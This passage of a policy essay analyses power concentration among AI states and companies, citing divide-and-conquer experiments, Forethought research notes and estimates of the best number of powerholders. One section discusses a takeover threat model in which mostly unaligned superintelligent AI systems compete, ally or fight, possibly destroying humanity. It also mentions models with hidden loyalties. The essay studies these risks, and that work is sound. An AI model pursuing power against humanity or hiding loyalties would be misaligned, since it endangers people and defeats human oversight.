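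Communication worked mainly when the bystander used it to commit to resisting. When both players signaled that they would resist, they succeeded in 48 to 70 percent of cases, compared with 1 to 4 percent when only the victim did. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), free conversation raised the success rate from 15 to 58 percent. In another experiment, Cason and Mui replaced each individual player with a group and found the same rates of resistance and abuse. That makes the results a little more relevant to governments, although a team of students is still very different from a cabinet.

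### Applying the game to AI powers

Suppose the leading AI power cuts off a small country's access to its models until the country drops a tax on the leader's companies. At the same time, the leader offers a third power cheaper chips. If the third power has the payoffs of group B, it will take the chips. It can easily justify this, because the leader can describe the cutoff as a security measure or an ordinary trade dispute.

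The third power can't use that ambiguity as an excuse not to act if the powers have agreed beforehand on what counts as a violation. The list of violations should be short and name specific acts, such as disabling another country's hospitals or withdrawing AI from them to extract a concession. An agreement to condemn "misuse of AI" would leave every bystander free to decide that no violation had occurred. The experiments also suggest that possible resisters should talk in private before they act and, where they can, avoid revealing who moved first. Several governments could jointly publish evidence of an attack without saying which of them had supplied it, but a government couldn't hide that it had stopped buying the attacker's goods.

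The analogy is weakest on who might be wronged next. Group B resists in the repeated game because it would otherwise lose 6 in every later round. A major power with nuclear weapons and frontier AI may expect to lose very little. If it would lose only 1, the *δ* needed to make resistance worthwhile rises from 0.25 to 0.67, and if it would lose nothing, resistance is not worthwhile at any *δ*. Self-interest can therefore lead equally vulnerable powers to protect one another, but it gives them much less reason to protect a small country and almost none to protect another ruler's subjects.

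The game also makes resistance too easy in some respects. Two groups that act together always defeat the ruler and lose 1 point each, whereas two powers that confronted a third could start a nuclear war. Each round starts with the same payoffs, but an AI power that gets away with abuse may be stronger in the next one. Oppressed people in another country often can't contribute to a joint effort, so a foreign power that wants to help may have to bear all the losses itself.

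But people sometimes punish abuse even when doing so hurts them. Some rewarded players did so in the laboratory, and voters have pushed governments into sanctions that harmed their own exporters. This willingness is probably the best hope for outsiders and foreign dissidents, but for it to help them, voters must know about the abuse and their government must listen to them.

### Whether several powers are safer than one

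Even unreliable rivals may be better than none. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue this for a world run by superintelligent AI systems. They imagine that each new system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, meaning its values match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome, but if many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side.

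Whether it is enough for a tenth of AI systems to be aligned depends on how many allies humanity needs. If each of 100 independent systems has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least five are aligned is about 98 percent, but the chance that at least twenty are is only about 0.2 percent. With many independent systems, the aligned share is almost certain to be close to a tenth, which is good if that is enough and disastrous if it isn't. A handful of powers, each relying on one model, would have too few systems for this to hold. With four independent models, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 34 percent.

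Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that humanity could have influence as a member of a coalition, as small states do in international politics. AI systems with different goals might want human support against one another. But people would need something to offer, and even then an alliance may not protect them. Poland was allied with Britain and France in 1939 and was still conquered.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several AI systems to one. Their main reservation is that the systems might fight for a long time and destroy humanity in the process, and they acknowledge that a high enough risk of conflict would reverse their conclusion. Suppose people would have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome under one system, a 50 percent chance under several at peace, and no chance if the systems fought. Several systems would then be better than one as long as the probability of lasting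 conflict was below 80 percent. If peace offered only a 15 percent chance, the limit would be about 33 percent.

Competition may not strip AI systems of every value that doesn't help them win, although some people fear it would. In humans, kindness, fairness and anger at cheats probably evolved under fierce competition, because cooperative groups did better than others. Such values help competitors who are roughly equal, gain from trade, expect to meet again and can recognize a cheat. AI systems that could read one another's code and remember every past dealing might cooperate more reliably than people do. Large gaps in power would make cooperation less reliable, since a system that can take what it wants has little use for a good reputation. Values that evolve this way also extend mainly to those who have something to trade, which may not include ordinary people.

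Arguments against having several powers include the greater number of possible wars and the pressure to cut corners on safety. Two powers form one pair that could fight, while five form ten. The world could also face these dangers without the benefit of powers that are really independent. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, for example, compete for customers, but a government that controlled all three could use them as a single project.

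### One Western project or several

The United States and its allies could merge their AI efforts, so they face a practical choice between one project and several. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which Forethought calls a rough research note, compares how the options would affect racing, concentration of power and security against theft.

A merger would end racing among Western companies, but the benefit may be smaller than it seems, since regulation could slow them down without a merger and teams inside a single project might also race. Competition also sometimes helps safety, when companies examine one another's models or publish safety research to look responsible.

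It is unclear how merging Western AI projects would affect the race with China. Pooling all Western compute could lengthen the American lead and give the merged project time to pause before its AI became dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response, try harder to steal the model, or even blockade Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

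A single project would be easier to protect in some ways because it would have fewer security systems to defend and help from the government's best experts. It would also be a more valuable target. Forethought thinks the model would be harder to steal but that China would be more determined to steal it, so a merger might do more to protect the model from criminals than from China.

The biggest difference between several competing companies and a single project is in how they limit power. Competing companies can check one another's models for hidden loyalties and other malpractice, and they can win customers by exposing it, a motive that a foreign government usually lacks. They also have to sell their best systems to keep up with one another, which puts powerful AI in more hands. A single project could license its model to many companies and accept outside oversight, but it could later abandon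 these policies, whereas several companies have to compete to survive.

Forethought finds it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but tentatively opposes one because it would concentrate power. The argument about exposing malpractice seems sound if the companies can inspect one another's products and the government doesn't punish a company for speaking up. Both conditions are less certain for secret military systems. Having several Western projects would also do little to protect people outside the West if all of them followed the same government's foreign policy.

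### How many people should hold power

Counting projects or countries can hide how many people make the decisions. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates how many *powerholders* (people who jointly shape the future) would lead to the best long-term outcome. It assumes that powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen living people do, and that, on the correct moral view, twice the resources can do twice as much good.

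One model has a few people who would devote vast resources to the right goals, a few rivals who want the same resources for incompatible goals, and a majority who care little about resources beyond a comfortable life nearby. The future's value is the share of distant resources that goes to the first group. If their rate in the population is *p* and the rivals' rate is *q*, the expected share with *N* powerholders is

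[*p*/(*p* + *q*)] × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ].

The second part is the chance that the powerholders include at least one person of either kind. With both rates at 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| Powerholders | Expected share of the best possible future |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |

These rates are guesses. Forethought's estimates for the first group range from 1 in 4 people to 1 in a million, and it finds that adding powerholders helps until there are about 100,000 to a million of them.

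A model of shared goods gives a similar figure. Suppose everyone mostly wants something personal but values a common good at a small fraction *m* as much. If *N* people each give up one unit for the common good, each receives *Nm* in value, so the deal is worthwhile when *N* is at least 1/*m*. If *m* is one in a thousand, the deal needs at least a thousand people. Forethought considers fractions down to one in a million plausible, so it is again useful to have up to a million powerholders, if that many people can strike a deal.

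Diversity also improves people's thinking, because a dictator surrounded by flatterers may never hear a good objection. Most of that benefit comes from the first 10 to 100 powerholders, but there could be reason to have about 10,000 so that someone defends a rare but important moral idea.

Having more powerholders also raises the chance that one of them would destroy everything. If one person in a million would do so, the chance of including such a person is about 1 percent with 10,000 powerholders and about 63 percent with a million. When Forethought adds these destroyers to the model of rare good actors, the best number of powerholders is about 10,000. Forethought thinks a single person probably could not do such damage, since others could foresee and prevent it.

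Forethought estimates that the right number of powerholders is roughly 10,000 to a million based on moral diversity alone, and expects a higher number once it also considers fairness and the character of people who seize power. These figures rest on guesses that span several orders of magnitude, so the range is much less informative than it looks. The estimates provide stronger grounds for rejecting very small numbers. A small group that took power together would also tend to think alike, so it would be less diverse than its size suggests.

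In late 2026 there are two leading AI states and a few leading companies. If one person controlled each of five powers, the model of rare good actors would give an expected share of 0.05 percent. With ten such powers, the share would be 0.1 percent. Giving 10,000 varied people a real say within a single power would raise it to 43 percent. The model leaves out whether the powers would restrain one another, so it doesn't show that having only one would be better. It does suggest that the values that shape the future depend more on who decides inside each power than on whether there are five powers or ten.
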